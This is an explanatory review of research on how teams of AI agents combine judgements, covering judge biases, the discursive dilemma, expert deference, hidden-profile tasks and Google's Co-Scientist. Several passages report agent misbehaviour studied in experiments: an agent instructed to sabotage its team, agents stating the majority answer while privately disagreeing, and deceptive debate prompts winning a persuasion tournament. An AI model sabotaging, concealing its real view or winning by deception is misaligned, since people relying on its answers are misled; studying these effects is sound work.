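The order of the answers can affect a model judge's verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this bias at up to 10–15 percentage points and recommends running each comparison in both orders, recording a tie if the verdict changes. Stronger models may be less prone to it. When Ai and colleagues had models choose between two options in the maternal health task, GPT-3.5 chose option A 76% of the time and a small Qwen model chose it 21% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 49.7% of the time.

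Answer length also influences AI judges, though not all in the same way. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges favoured longer answers regardless of content. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalised padding but still rewarded more complete answers. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that read both images and text, found them more easily swayed by length than by order.

The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* also tended to score their own answers higher than those of other models. A model may prefer its own answer because it is better, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) warns that this is hard to distinguish from bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that telling a judge who wrote an answer can bias the verdict in either direction. It also cites earlier work on a bandwagon effect, which is a danger when a judge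 can see how many agents support each answer.

A designer can reduce these problems by removing names and vote counts, shuffling the answers and running the judge on a base model that none of the agents use. Some designs show the judge only a summary of the debate. This limits the effect of length, but the verdict then depends on what the summariser leaves out. In an oversight debate the judge is weaker than the debaters, so it has more trouble recognising a good argument.

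Unlike a judge, a lead agent with the last word has done part of the work itself, so it may have its own answer to defend. The findings on self-preference are a reason to be wary of this arrangement. The team's accuracy depends mainly on which agent the designer puts in charge. In the team with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, making the chemist agent the lead on membrane questions gives the same answers as the best weighted vote. If the economist agent led instead and ignored the chemist, the team would be right only 60% of the time. If the chemist's colleagues were each right 80% of the time, a chemist lead that ignored them would make the team 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the best weighted vote.

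### A learned combiner

A designer can train a program to predict which answer is right instead of choosing weights. Kallem (2026) did this in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, using answers from three small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The program received measurements of how closely each answer resembled the others, how it was worded, how sound a checking model found its reasoning, how confident the model that gave it was and how well that model had done on similar questions. It learned how these measurements relate to being right by training on questions with known answers.

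On four sets of questions covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, majority voting averaged 52.2%, the best single member 55.6% and the best combiner 60.3%. Logistic regression, a much simpler combiner, reached 58.0%, about half of the best combiner's gain over the best single member. In tests on another version, removing the measurements of similarity lowered the score by 5.1 points, and removing confidence and past performance lowered it by 3.8.

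Unlike fixed weights, a combiner can learn that agreement is good evidence on some kinds of question and poor evidence on others. However, the tests used only 200 questions per set, so the lead on common sense is about six questions. One of Kallem's examples is also hard to believe, because it describes a large group of models repeating a vaccine myth while two others answered cautiously, but the experiment had only three models. Kallem acknowledges that the combiner may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, needs retraining when the models change and may amplify a bias that all the models share.

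### When majorities contradict one another

A decision such as whether to build the hydrogen plant depends on several questions, and the votes on them may not fit together. Suppose the agents agree that the company should build if, and only if, the membrane lasts long enough and costs fall enough. They judge as follows:

| | Membrane lasts? | Costs fall enough? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Yes | No | No |
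| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Economist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but most agents accept the first condition, most accept the second, and most reject the plant that depends on both. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant broke it, yet most may also find the defendant not liable.

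List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It treats all agents alike.
- It treats all statements alike, so the team's verdict on a statement depends only on which agents accept it.
- The team's judgments are complete and consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

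The table is enough to prove this for three agents. Two agents accept that the membrane lasts, two accept that costs fall enough, and two accept that these are not both true. A rule that treats agents and statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because a team that rejects "not both" must accept "both", and therefore that the membrane lasts, which it has rejected.

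A team has to give up one of the conditions. It can let one agent decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. It can hope that discussion brings the agents' views into line, since majority votes are consistent if the number of agents is odd and they can be placed in a single order where, for every statement, those who accept it are all at one end. Or it can vote on the two premises and deduce the decision from the results, which here means building the plant, although two of the three agents oppose it.

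Linear pooling also avoids the contradiction, because the average of several consistent sets of probabilities is consistent. The team might give each condition a 65% chance of holding and both together a 45% chance. Somebody still has to decide whether a 45% chance is high enough to justify building.

### Giving each premise to its specialist

A team of specialists can also let the chemist agent decide whether the membrane lasts and the economist agent decide whether costs fall enough. The decision about the plant then follows logically from their two answers. This rule treats both agents and statements unequally, but the differences reflect what each agent knows.

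Letting each specialist decide its own condition can also be more accurate. Suppose each specialist is right about its own condition 90% of the time, the other agents are right about it 60% of the time, and all errors are independent. If both conditions hold, the specialists approve the plant 81% of the time, compared with 63% for majority votes on the two conditions and 47% for a direct vote on the plant. If costs would fall but the membrane would fail, the specialists wrongly approve the plant 9% of the time, compared with 16% for votes on the conditions and 11% for a direct vote.

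This fails when the premises interact. Running the cells at a higher current makes more hydrogen from the same equipment but wears out the membrane faster. The chemist agent might say that the membrane lasts, assuming a moderate current, while the economist agent says that costs fall enough, assuming a high one. Each claim can be right at its assumed current, but the plant would still fail because it can't run at both currents at once.

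The team may even overrule a view that all its members share. Suppose every agent agrees that the membrane can't be durable while costs stay low. The chemist agent expects a durable membrane and high costs, the economist agent expects low costs and a worn-out membrane, and the engineer agent expects neither durability nor low costs. If the chemist agent has the final say on durability and the economist agent has the final say on costs, the team accepts both conditions and approves a plant that every agent opposes. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove more generally that, under plausible assumptions, giving two or more members the final say on particular statements is incompatible with always respecting unanimous judgments. The team could have the economist agent estimate costs using the chemist agent's assumed current, but then a mistake by the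 chemist agent would affect both answers.

Some premises also have no clear owner. The question of membrane life could go to the chemist agent, because the membrane degrades chemically, or to the engineer agent, because how long it lasts depends on how the plant is run. In the table, the chemist says yes and the engineer says no, so whoever assigns that question also decides whether the company builds the plant.

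## Do teams of agents use what their best-informed member knows?

A designer who knows which agent is the specialist on a question can give that agent more weight or the final say. In many teams, though, the agents discuss the question as equals, so the specialist's knowledge helps only if the others act on it. They may hear the specialist's view but not adopt it, or the specialist may never mention the fact that would have changed their answer.

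### One expert among four agents

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four agents without assigned roles. Each agent answered the question alone and then shared its answer with the others. The agents discussed the question for four rounds, speaking in random order, and each gave a final answer. A majority vote decided the team's answer, with ties broken at random.

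Three of the tasks came from research on human teams. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon or a fire on a yacht. The error is the sum of how many places each item is from its position in the official ranking, so an item in third place that belongs first adds two. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates, and the facts shared by all the agents point to the wrong ranking. Pappu and colleagues made one agent the expert by giving it the reasoning behind the official ranking or, in Student Body President, all the hidden facts.

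The team's shortfall against its expert has two parts. The *identification gap* is the difference in performance between a team that doesn't know who the expert is and one that does. The *leveraging gap* is the difference between a team that knows and the expert working alone.

| Average error (lower is better) | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Expert alone | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
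| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, where the leveraging gap was about ten points. In the election, it removed a little under half of the shortfall. The last column shows that discussion itself did little harm, since four agents that all had the expert's information did about as well as one.

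These teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models from 2024, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models. The tasks also make deferring to the expert look better than it often is, because the expert had the reasoning behind the official ranking and its colleagues could hardly improve on its answer. In the hydrogen team, by contrast, the engineer agent may well know something that the chemist agent needs.

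Pappu and colleagues also tested something closer to a team of specialists by dividing the expert information among the four agents. When they told the team who knew what, the error on the election task fell from 5.0 to 3.8, compared with 2.6 for a single agent that had all the facts. On the moon task, the error stayed near 29, compared with 16 for the single agent. The election task may be easier to divide because each agent knew the hidden facts about one candidate, whereas the moon task's ranking of 15 items has to combine judgements from all the agents.

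### What the headline figures compare

Pappu and colleagues then formed teams from different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here the expert for each question was whichever model did best on it.

| Accuracy | Vote without discussion | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Best single member | Ideal choice of agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
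| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 14.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

The ideal in the last column picks an agent with the right answer on every question that at least one agent gets right. The paper's main result is that teams score 6.3% to 41.1% below this ideal, and its conclusion is that this happens even when teams know who the expert is. But those figures come from teams that did not know. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ideal scores 47.5%. The team that did not know who the expert was scored 28%, which is 41.1% below the ideal, while the team that knew scored 36%,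 or 24% below.

The teams look much better when compared with their best single member. Without being told which member was the expert, they scored within two points of it on four benchmarks but fell 10.5 points behind on MATH-500. When told, they beat the expert on four benchmarks and came within half a point on MMLU Pro. With 100 questions per benchmark, a lead of a point or two means little, but three of the leads were five to eight points, which is harder to dismiss.

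Naming the experts this way requires the answer key, which no designer would have in practice. On SimpleQA, the agents' instructions even included the statement that the expert's first answer was "known to be correct". A team that always copied the named agent would have matched the ideal, so the teams didn't fully use what they were told. On Humanity's Last Exam, they answered 11 or 12 fewer questions in 100 correctly, on balance, than such a team would have.

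Discussion also beat a plain vote on all five benchmarks, unlike in Choi and colleagues' experiments with identical agents. The gain was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 scored 29% alone and the other three models scored 12.5% to 15%. The weaker models could outvote GPT-5 when there was no discussion. After discussion, the team did almost as well as GPT-5, so the weaker models must often have adopted its answers without being told to.

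### When nobody knows who is best

A company that knew GPT-5 was the strongest member could have used it alone and saved the cost of the team. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) shows why it can be hard to know which member is strongest. In the study, three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, answered alone and then exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus. They estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup.

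On all three tasks, the consensus was more accurate than the average of the models' first answers. Just showing the models one another's estimates of the disks helped less than letting them talk. Teams of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking on the disks and the papers, the two tasks where Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried them.

On each task, the best model's own answers still beat the mixed teams' consensus. Google's model was best on the disks and the football but the weakest of the three on the papers, where Anthropic's was best. A designer who picked a model for its success with the disks would therefore have picked the wrong one for the papers. A mixed team is a reasonable choice when there are no test results for the kind of question at hand. When there are results, it is a reasonable choice only if it beats the model that did best on them.

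### Compromise in place of deference

Pappu and colleagues looked at the transcripts to find out why their teams failed to follow a known expert. In one discussion of the moon task, some agents wanted to move a portable heating unit up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and that their spacesuits control temperature. Another agent called these points valid and proposed eighth place as a compromise.

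This treats the expert's view as one more opinion to average. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item 13th and the others rank it 5th. Settling on 8th adds five to the error, while deferring to the expert adds nothing. Weighting each member's vote by the log-odds that the member is right would let a sufficiently accurate expert outvote all three colleagues, but in these teams the expert had one vote in four and had to persuade the others.

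Pappu and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label how agents responded to disagreements with the expert in about 30 discussions per task. They compared these labels with how much worse each team did than its expert. On the moon task, the gap was larger when other agents proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55) and when the expert gave way more often (0.58). It was smaller when the others deferred more (−0.44). The corresponding correlations on the election task were 0.69, 0.61 and −0.68. On Lost at Sea, the correlations were all weak and not statistically significant.

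Correlations like these don't prove that compromise caused the errors, since agents that start further apart have more to compromise about. Changing the agents' instructions gives better evidence. An automated search for better wording produced a prompt that told the agents to copy the expert's ranking unless they had a very strong reason not to. On the moon task, this cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone still did better, at 13.6, and if copying the expert is the best policy, there is little reason to hold the discussion.

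As Pappu and colleagues increased team size from two agents to four and then eight, teams tended to fall further short of their expert on all three tasks, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. Each new agent adds another opinion to accommodate and reduces the expert's share of the vote.

Compromise may also protect a team from a bad member. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, but the teams' results hardly suffered. They suggest that compromise diluted the saboteur's influence just as it dilutes an expert's. The majority vote is another possible explanation, because a single agent's ranking can't win unless others adopt it. The experiment had only three runs per condition. None of its teams had an expert, so it doesn't show whether one team can both resist a saboteur and follow an expert.

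Pappu and colleagues also suggest that agents compromise because developers train models to be helpful and agreeable. They did not test this hypothesis, which would require comparing the models with versions that had not had this training.

### Do people defer to experts?

Pappu and colleagues say that, unlike their agents, human teams reliably match their best member once the team knows who that is. They base this on earlier studies, such as one by Bonner and colleagues in 2002, and did not test human teams themselves.

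Other research suggests a smaller difference between people and the agents. Researchers say a team has weak synergy when it beats its average member and strong synergy when it beats its best one, as *Collective intelligence in teams* explains. *Cognitive synergy in groups and group-to-individual transfer of decision-making competencies* concludes that strong synergy is hard to achieve. One reason may be what *Making better decisions in groups* calls equality bias, a tendency in small groups to weight everyone's opinion equally, whatever their ability. People in small groups also match one another's expressed confidence, which makes the better members harder to identify.

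The way people communicate matters too. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes experiments in which two people tried to detect a faint signal and the experimenters made the task harder for one of them. Pairs that talked freely did worse than the better partner alone, even when the same person had the harder task every time. The disadvantage disappeared when partners could express their confidence only through a non-verbal system the experimenters supplied.

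A rule can also help a group use its best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014) compared groups given a rule to collaborate with groups given a rule to find their best member and build on that person's work. Groups learned their rule either directly or through an analogy. Those that learned the best-member rule by analogy were the most likely to achieve strong synergy, which means performing better than their best member.

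### Facts that only one agent has

In the survival tasks, an expert at least told the others its answer. In a hidden-profile task, no agent can work out the right answer at first, because the facts they all share favour a wrong option and the facts that would correct it are split among them. The hydrogen team could easily face this problem. Perhaps only the chemist agent knows that the membrane wears out in fewer hours when the power fluctuates, and only the economist agent has read the contract for wind power. Neither fact looks alarming alone, and neither agent knows that the other lacks its information.

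Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that the city and the town are well prepared and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and a second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the road to North Hill.

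Across 15 models, teams got 30.1% of answers right after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% for its teams and 98.1% for a single agent. Models that did well as single agents did not always form good teams, and GPT-5 teams did no better than teams running on some smaller models.

Li and colleagues designed the tasks to mislead. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and a task stayed in the set only if agents usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed without them. The result shows that the agents could use the missing facts but often did not get them from one another. Because of this design, the 30.1% is not an estimate of how often teams fail in ordinary work.

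An experiment on 18 of the tasks supports this explanation. When every agent had to state all its facts in the first round, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent that summarises the discussion can't include facts that nobody has mentioned, and adding one raised accuracy to only 24.1% and 71.3% respectively.

Stating everything is impractical when each agent has read thousands of pages, so Li and colleagues tried a lighter procedure. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy reached 80.0% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 agents did less well when they were only told to share all their information, scoring 46.7% on three of the tasks.

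Telling one agent to dissent improved GPT-4.1 teams' results on those three tasks from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash teams fell from 88.9% to 30.6%, so a general instruction to dissent evidently can't replace a request for facts.

People also find these tasks difficult. *Consilience* (2026), a later proposal for controlling discussion between agents, cites a review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of human experiments in which groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew. Li and colleagues gave three of their tasks to groups of four people. Discussion raised the groups' accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts. People closed a little over half of the gap between their initial accuracy and the accuracy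 with all the facts, and agents closed about a third.

### Agents that keep their disagreement private

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied what happens when an agent disagrees with the majority but doesn't say so. Each round, they asked every agent for one answer to share with the team and another that no other agent would see. The private answer may not be what the model "really" believes, but comparing the two shows how often agents go along with a majority in public.

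Their mathematical model starts with a team in which nearly every agent is wrong and a few are right. An agent with the right answer withholds it with probability *c* and states the majority's answer instead. It then adopts that answer privately with probability *a*, so the correct minority shrinks at a rate of *ca*. If the agent speaks up, it and others may reconsider. This produces right answers at a net rate of *γ*, so the minority grows at a rate of (1 − *c*)*γ*. Growth exceeds loss when *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *γ* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, for instance, the team can recover only if agents withhold their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

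Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. As the theory predicts, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate exceeded the threshold, both on HiddenBench and on a hidden-profile task that the researchers designed. The pattern was unclear on a set of questions that required connecting several facts. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value the team's cohesion.

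Models that reason before answering withheld their disagreement less often, but they were also quicker to adopt the majority's answer privately, which lowered their threshold. They mostly shared evidence for the answer they already favoured. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, shared the decisive facts more often and gained more from discussion. The stronger models also gained more from discussion with reasoning turned off.

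The theory considers only whether answers are right or wrong, and it underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority. These recoveries happened when agents revealed hidden facts. Designers should therefore ask agents for any evidence against their answer, as well as any disagreement with the majority.

### When is it worth splitting the evidence?

If one agent can read everything, the simplest solution is to give it all the facts. In *Cross-domain benchmarks reveal when coordinated AI agents improve scientific inference*, Wang and Buehler (2026) compared this approach, using combined summaries, with workflows in which specialised agents collected different kinds of evidence. Three of their four tests involved separating real cases from controls. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen control, which is 0.5 for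 guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| | Best single kind of evidence reported | Combined summary | Specialised workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging insect-borne diseases | 0.667 | 0.736 | 0.944 |
| Planets around other stars | 0.708 | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| Historical paradigm shifts in science | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

For the paradigm shifts, citation patterns alone did as well as all the evidence together. For the planets, combining evidence helped a lot, but the simple summary did almost as well as the specialised workflow. The workflow had a clear advantage only in the disease test, which covered 12 outbreaks or expansions and 12 controls.

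That advantage probably has little to do with how the agents worked together. The agents helped gather and interpret evidence, but fixed formulas produced the scores, and the agents did not argue about them. In the disease test, the workflow's formula gave 60% of the maximum score for having climate, ecological and medical signals, and 40% for how many years each signal came before experts recognised the outbreak. The combined summary lacked those dates and counted only which signals were present. It lacked dates in the planet test too, but there they made up only 10% of the workflow's maximum score, which may explain the near tie. A single agent that had the dates could have applied the same formula.

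The fourth test turned the properties of 16 drugs into musical harmonies, to see whether drugs of the same class ended up close together. The nearest neighbour belonged to the same class for 69% of the drugs, compared with 31% with a standard chemical fingerprint, but a standard chemical method did slightly better when Wang and Buehler looked at the three nearest neighbours.

Wang and Buehler conclude that where a summary does equally well, the benefit of separate agents is that they record where each piece of evidence came from. In the planet test, for example, an astronomer can see which candidates follow-up observations had not confirmed. A single agent could also keep such a record if it could read all the sources.

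## Can agents decide by argument which scientific hypothesis to test?

Wang and Buehler could score their workflows immediately because they already knew which planets and outbreaks were real. A researcher with a new hypothesis usually has to wait for an experiment, and AI can suggest hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them. In a survey of 637 US and UK researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). The same study found that AI helps less in the laboratory (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). A team of agents that could identify the hypotheses most worth testing would therefore save a lot of time.

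Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on Gemini models, tries to decide by argument which hypotheses to test. A researcher gives it a goal, and it returns a ranked list of hypotheses with a research proposal. Its developers described an early version in 2025 and published their latest results in *Nature* in May 2026.

### Six agents and a supervisor

Suppose the hydrogen company's researchers ask why membranes wear out in fewer hours on wind power. A supervisor agent breaks this question into tasks for six other agents. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) groups their work into three phases: generating ideas, debating them and evolving them.

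In the first phase, a generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, for instance that sudden changes in power create hot spots in the membrane. A proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which shows how many distinct ideas the team has.

In the second phase, a reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. Its most thorough review splits a hypothesis into assumptions and checks them separately. The hot-spot hypothesis, for example, assumes both that a jump in power heats parts of the membrane and that the heat is enough to damage it. The system uses most of its computation for verification, including checks against scientific papers and databases. A ranking agent then runs a tournament between the hypotheses.

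In the third phase, an evolution agent refines and combines the leading hypotheses. Its new versions enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a revision must beat the original to displace it. A meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms in the reviews and adds them to the other agents' instructions. For example, if reviews often criticise hypotheses for suggesting no experiment that could refute them, the generation agent reads that criticism before proposing more. This changes only the agents' instructions, because the system does not retrain the model.

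### Inside a match

In the 2025 version, every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. The ranking agent favours matches between similar hypotheses and gives more matches to new and highly rated ones. It makes a single comparison for lower-rated hypotheses, but for the top ones it simulates a debate among a panel of experts, who summarise both hypotheses, question them and look for weaknesses. The panel usually names the better hypothesis after three to five turns. The developers hoped that the longer exchange would also make the verdict depend less on which hypothesis was presented first.

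One model writes both the arguments and the verdict, so the match is closer to a single judge weighing both sides than to a debate between specialists who know different things. No agent can give in to a majority, but the verdict is still subject to the biases of model judges.

The ratings use the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected chance that A wins is

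*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

In the usual chess version, A's rating then changes by *K*(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>), where *S*<sub>A</sub> is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much one match counts. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose the hot-spot hypothesis has a rating of 1,400. Its opponent, rated 1,200, is the hypothesis that gases leak through the membrane at low power and form chemicals that attack it. The formula gives the hot-spot hypothesis a 76% chance of winning. With *K* at 32, a win would move the ratings to about 1,408 and 1,192, and a loss would move them to about 1,376 and 1,224. The loss changes the ratings about three times as much because it was less likely.

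After many matches, the ratings settle where the formula's predictions fit the judge's choices. If the judge picks the more familiar of two equally good hypotheses 70% of the time, the familiar one ends up about 147 points ahead. More matches would measure this gap more precisely but would not correct it. Google DeepMind compares the tournament to AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for playing Go and the video game StarCraft II. In those games the rules determine the winner, but in Co-Scientist a model's opinion does.

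The choice of pairs can also distort the ranking. If chemical explanations are mostly paired with each other, the comparison between the best chemical explanation and the best mechanical one may depend on only a few matches.

### Do higher ratings mean better hypotheses?

Google's researchers reported in 2025 that, across 203 research goals, both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose as the system spent more time on a problem. This is weak evidence that debate and feedback help, because generating more hypotheses would produce some of the rise even if the agents learned nothing from criticism. If the strength of new hypotheses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, the best of ten will on average be 154 points above the mean, and the best of a hundred 251 points above it. To show that debate and feedback help, a developer has to compare the system with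 one that generates just as many hypotheses without them.

The researchers also had specialists set 15 difficult goals and supply their best guesses at solutions. Given enough time, Co-Scientist's hypotheses earned higher ratings than those guesses and than answers from other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But the ratings came from Co-Scientist's own judge. Co-Scientist had used that judge's verdicts to revise its hypotheses, while the specialists and other models had not revised their answers this way. Its higher ratings may therefore be partly the result of revising hypotheses to score well with that particular judge.

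Questions with known answers are a better test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Pappu and colleagues also used, Co-Scientist's higher-rated answers were more often correct. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. The judge can evidently pick out many correct answers to exam questions, but it may do worse on a new hypothesis, because there is less published evidence to judge it by.

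*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether arguments that win debates lead to the truth. Two debaters read a short story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. A judge who had not seen the story picked an answer. The debaters' prompts came in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and deception, with five prompts per style. After each tournament, the researchers discarded half of the prompts in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. In a run with a small model and ten questions, prompts with higher Elo ratings led to more correct verdicts on new questions, with a correlation of 0.892.

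This correlation probably overstates how well the ratings distinguish between good arguments. It includes a control style called "inept", for which the researchers deliberately kept the worst prompts, and it is easier to tell a bad argument from a competent one than to rank two competent ones. In another run, rational prompts did best for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. A system that keeps revising its ideas to suit one judge could similarly end up favouring deceptive arguments.

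However, competing to persuade did not make the verdicts less accurate overall. Reedi and colleagues also selected prompts for how well pairs of debaters helped the judge find the right answer, and the prompts selected for persuasion did as well or better on new questions.

Expert ratings don't depend on Co-Scientist's judge, but there are few of them. In the 2025 evaluation, specialists compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three other models on 11 goals, without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Its average scores were 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so Co-Scientist beat chance by about one and a half places in total across the 11 goals. This difference is too small to show that experts prefer its hypotheses.

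### Three laboratory tests

The best evidence for Co-Scientist comes from experiments. In the first, it suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose five to test, and three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The specialists then tested three drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and one, KIRA6, worked. These are useful leads, but many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients.

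The second test concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Co-Scientist proposed three treatment targets that help control which genes are active. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced fibrosis in small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in 2025 that an outside researcher, Steven O'Reilly, saw nothing new in this, because the drugs were already known to act against fibrosis.

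In the third case, the answer was known but unpublished. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London studied pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside the shells of viruses. They had found that these pieces can enter many species because they pick up tails from different viruses. When they asked Co-Scientist how the DNA spread so widely, it ranked this explanation first. Le Page noted that they had given the system the team's 2023 paper, which already described the DNA taking viral tails. The system therefore had less to work out than it first appeared, though it still had to choose this explanation over others.

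People set the goals in all three cases, and in the leukaemia study they also chose which suggestions to test. Nature Asia reports that the developers of Co-Scientist and of Robin, another system for biological research published the same day, emphasise that a scientist would always be involved. Researchers can therefore find good hypotheses with Co-Scientist's help, but the three cases don't show how much the tournament contributed.

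To find out, researchers would have to test some low-rated hypotheses too. A laboratory could test the 20 highest-rated and the 20 lowest-rated without knowing the ratings. If ten of the top group succeeded, the tournament would be valuable for choosing experiments if only two of the bottom group did, but nearly useless if nine did. None of the three studies made this comparison. Such tests may soon become cheaper, because Google's researchers have extended the system to operate laboratory equipment, according to *No. 023*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science (Torres, 2026).

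### A lead agent instead of a tournament

In the Virtual Lab, which Swanson, Zou and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, AI agents make decisions in meetings. A human researcher sets the agenda, and a lead agent called the principal investigator chooses specialist agents for the project. In a team meeting, the lead agent gives its initial view, the specialists respond in turn, and a critic agent looks for mistakes. The lead agent then sums up and asks further questions. After a set number of rounds, it records the team's decision. The researchers could also run the same meeting several times and have an agent merge the results.

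The researchers used this system to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments, against newer variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. The lead agent picked an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist. The team decided to modify four existing nanobodies and chose three programs to score the changes. The researchers made and tested 92 designs. Two bound better to a newer variant and still bound strongly to the original virus.

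The agents argued about how to search, while a formula that combined the three programs' scores ranked the designs. This has an advantage over Co-Scientist's tournament, because how well an agent argues does not affect the scores from a program that predicts how a protein folds. But the method only works when suitable programs exist, and no comparable program can score a new explanation of how bacteria exchange genes.

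The Virtual Lab also depends heavily on its lead agent, which speaks first and last. If its first idea is poor, the specialists may spend the meeting improving that idea without proposing another. Repeating the meeting helps only if the lead agent starts with different ideas each time. A tournament makes it easier to consider several ideas, but it takes many more comparisons. The two new nanobodies don't show which approach is better, since a single agent might have chosen the same programs.

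### Do these systems favour established ideas?

*Against Homogeneous Consensus*, a position paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that agents trained to be coherent and to agree reinforce the dominant theories in a field. It proposes pairing a Proposer, which follows the consensus, with a Challenger that tries to refute it. The two keep arguing, and the system preserves any conflict they cannot resolve. In a simulated discussion of what causes Alzheimer's disease, agents set up this way raised the hypothesis that infections play a part, which the paper says ordinary agents ignore.

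The simulation is very weak evidence. It covers one disease, and the paper calls it illustrative. Researchers had been discussing the infection hypothesis for decades, so it is unsurprising that an agent told to challenge the main theory would mention it. A simulation also cannot show that the hypothesis is right, and one example gives little indication of how many bad ideas a Challenger raises for every good one.

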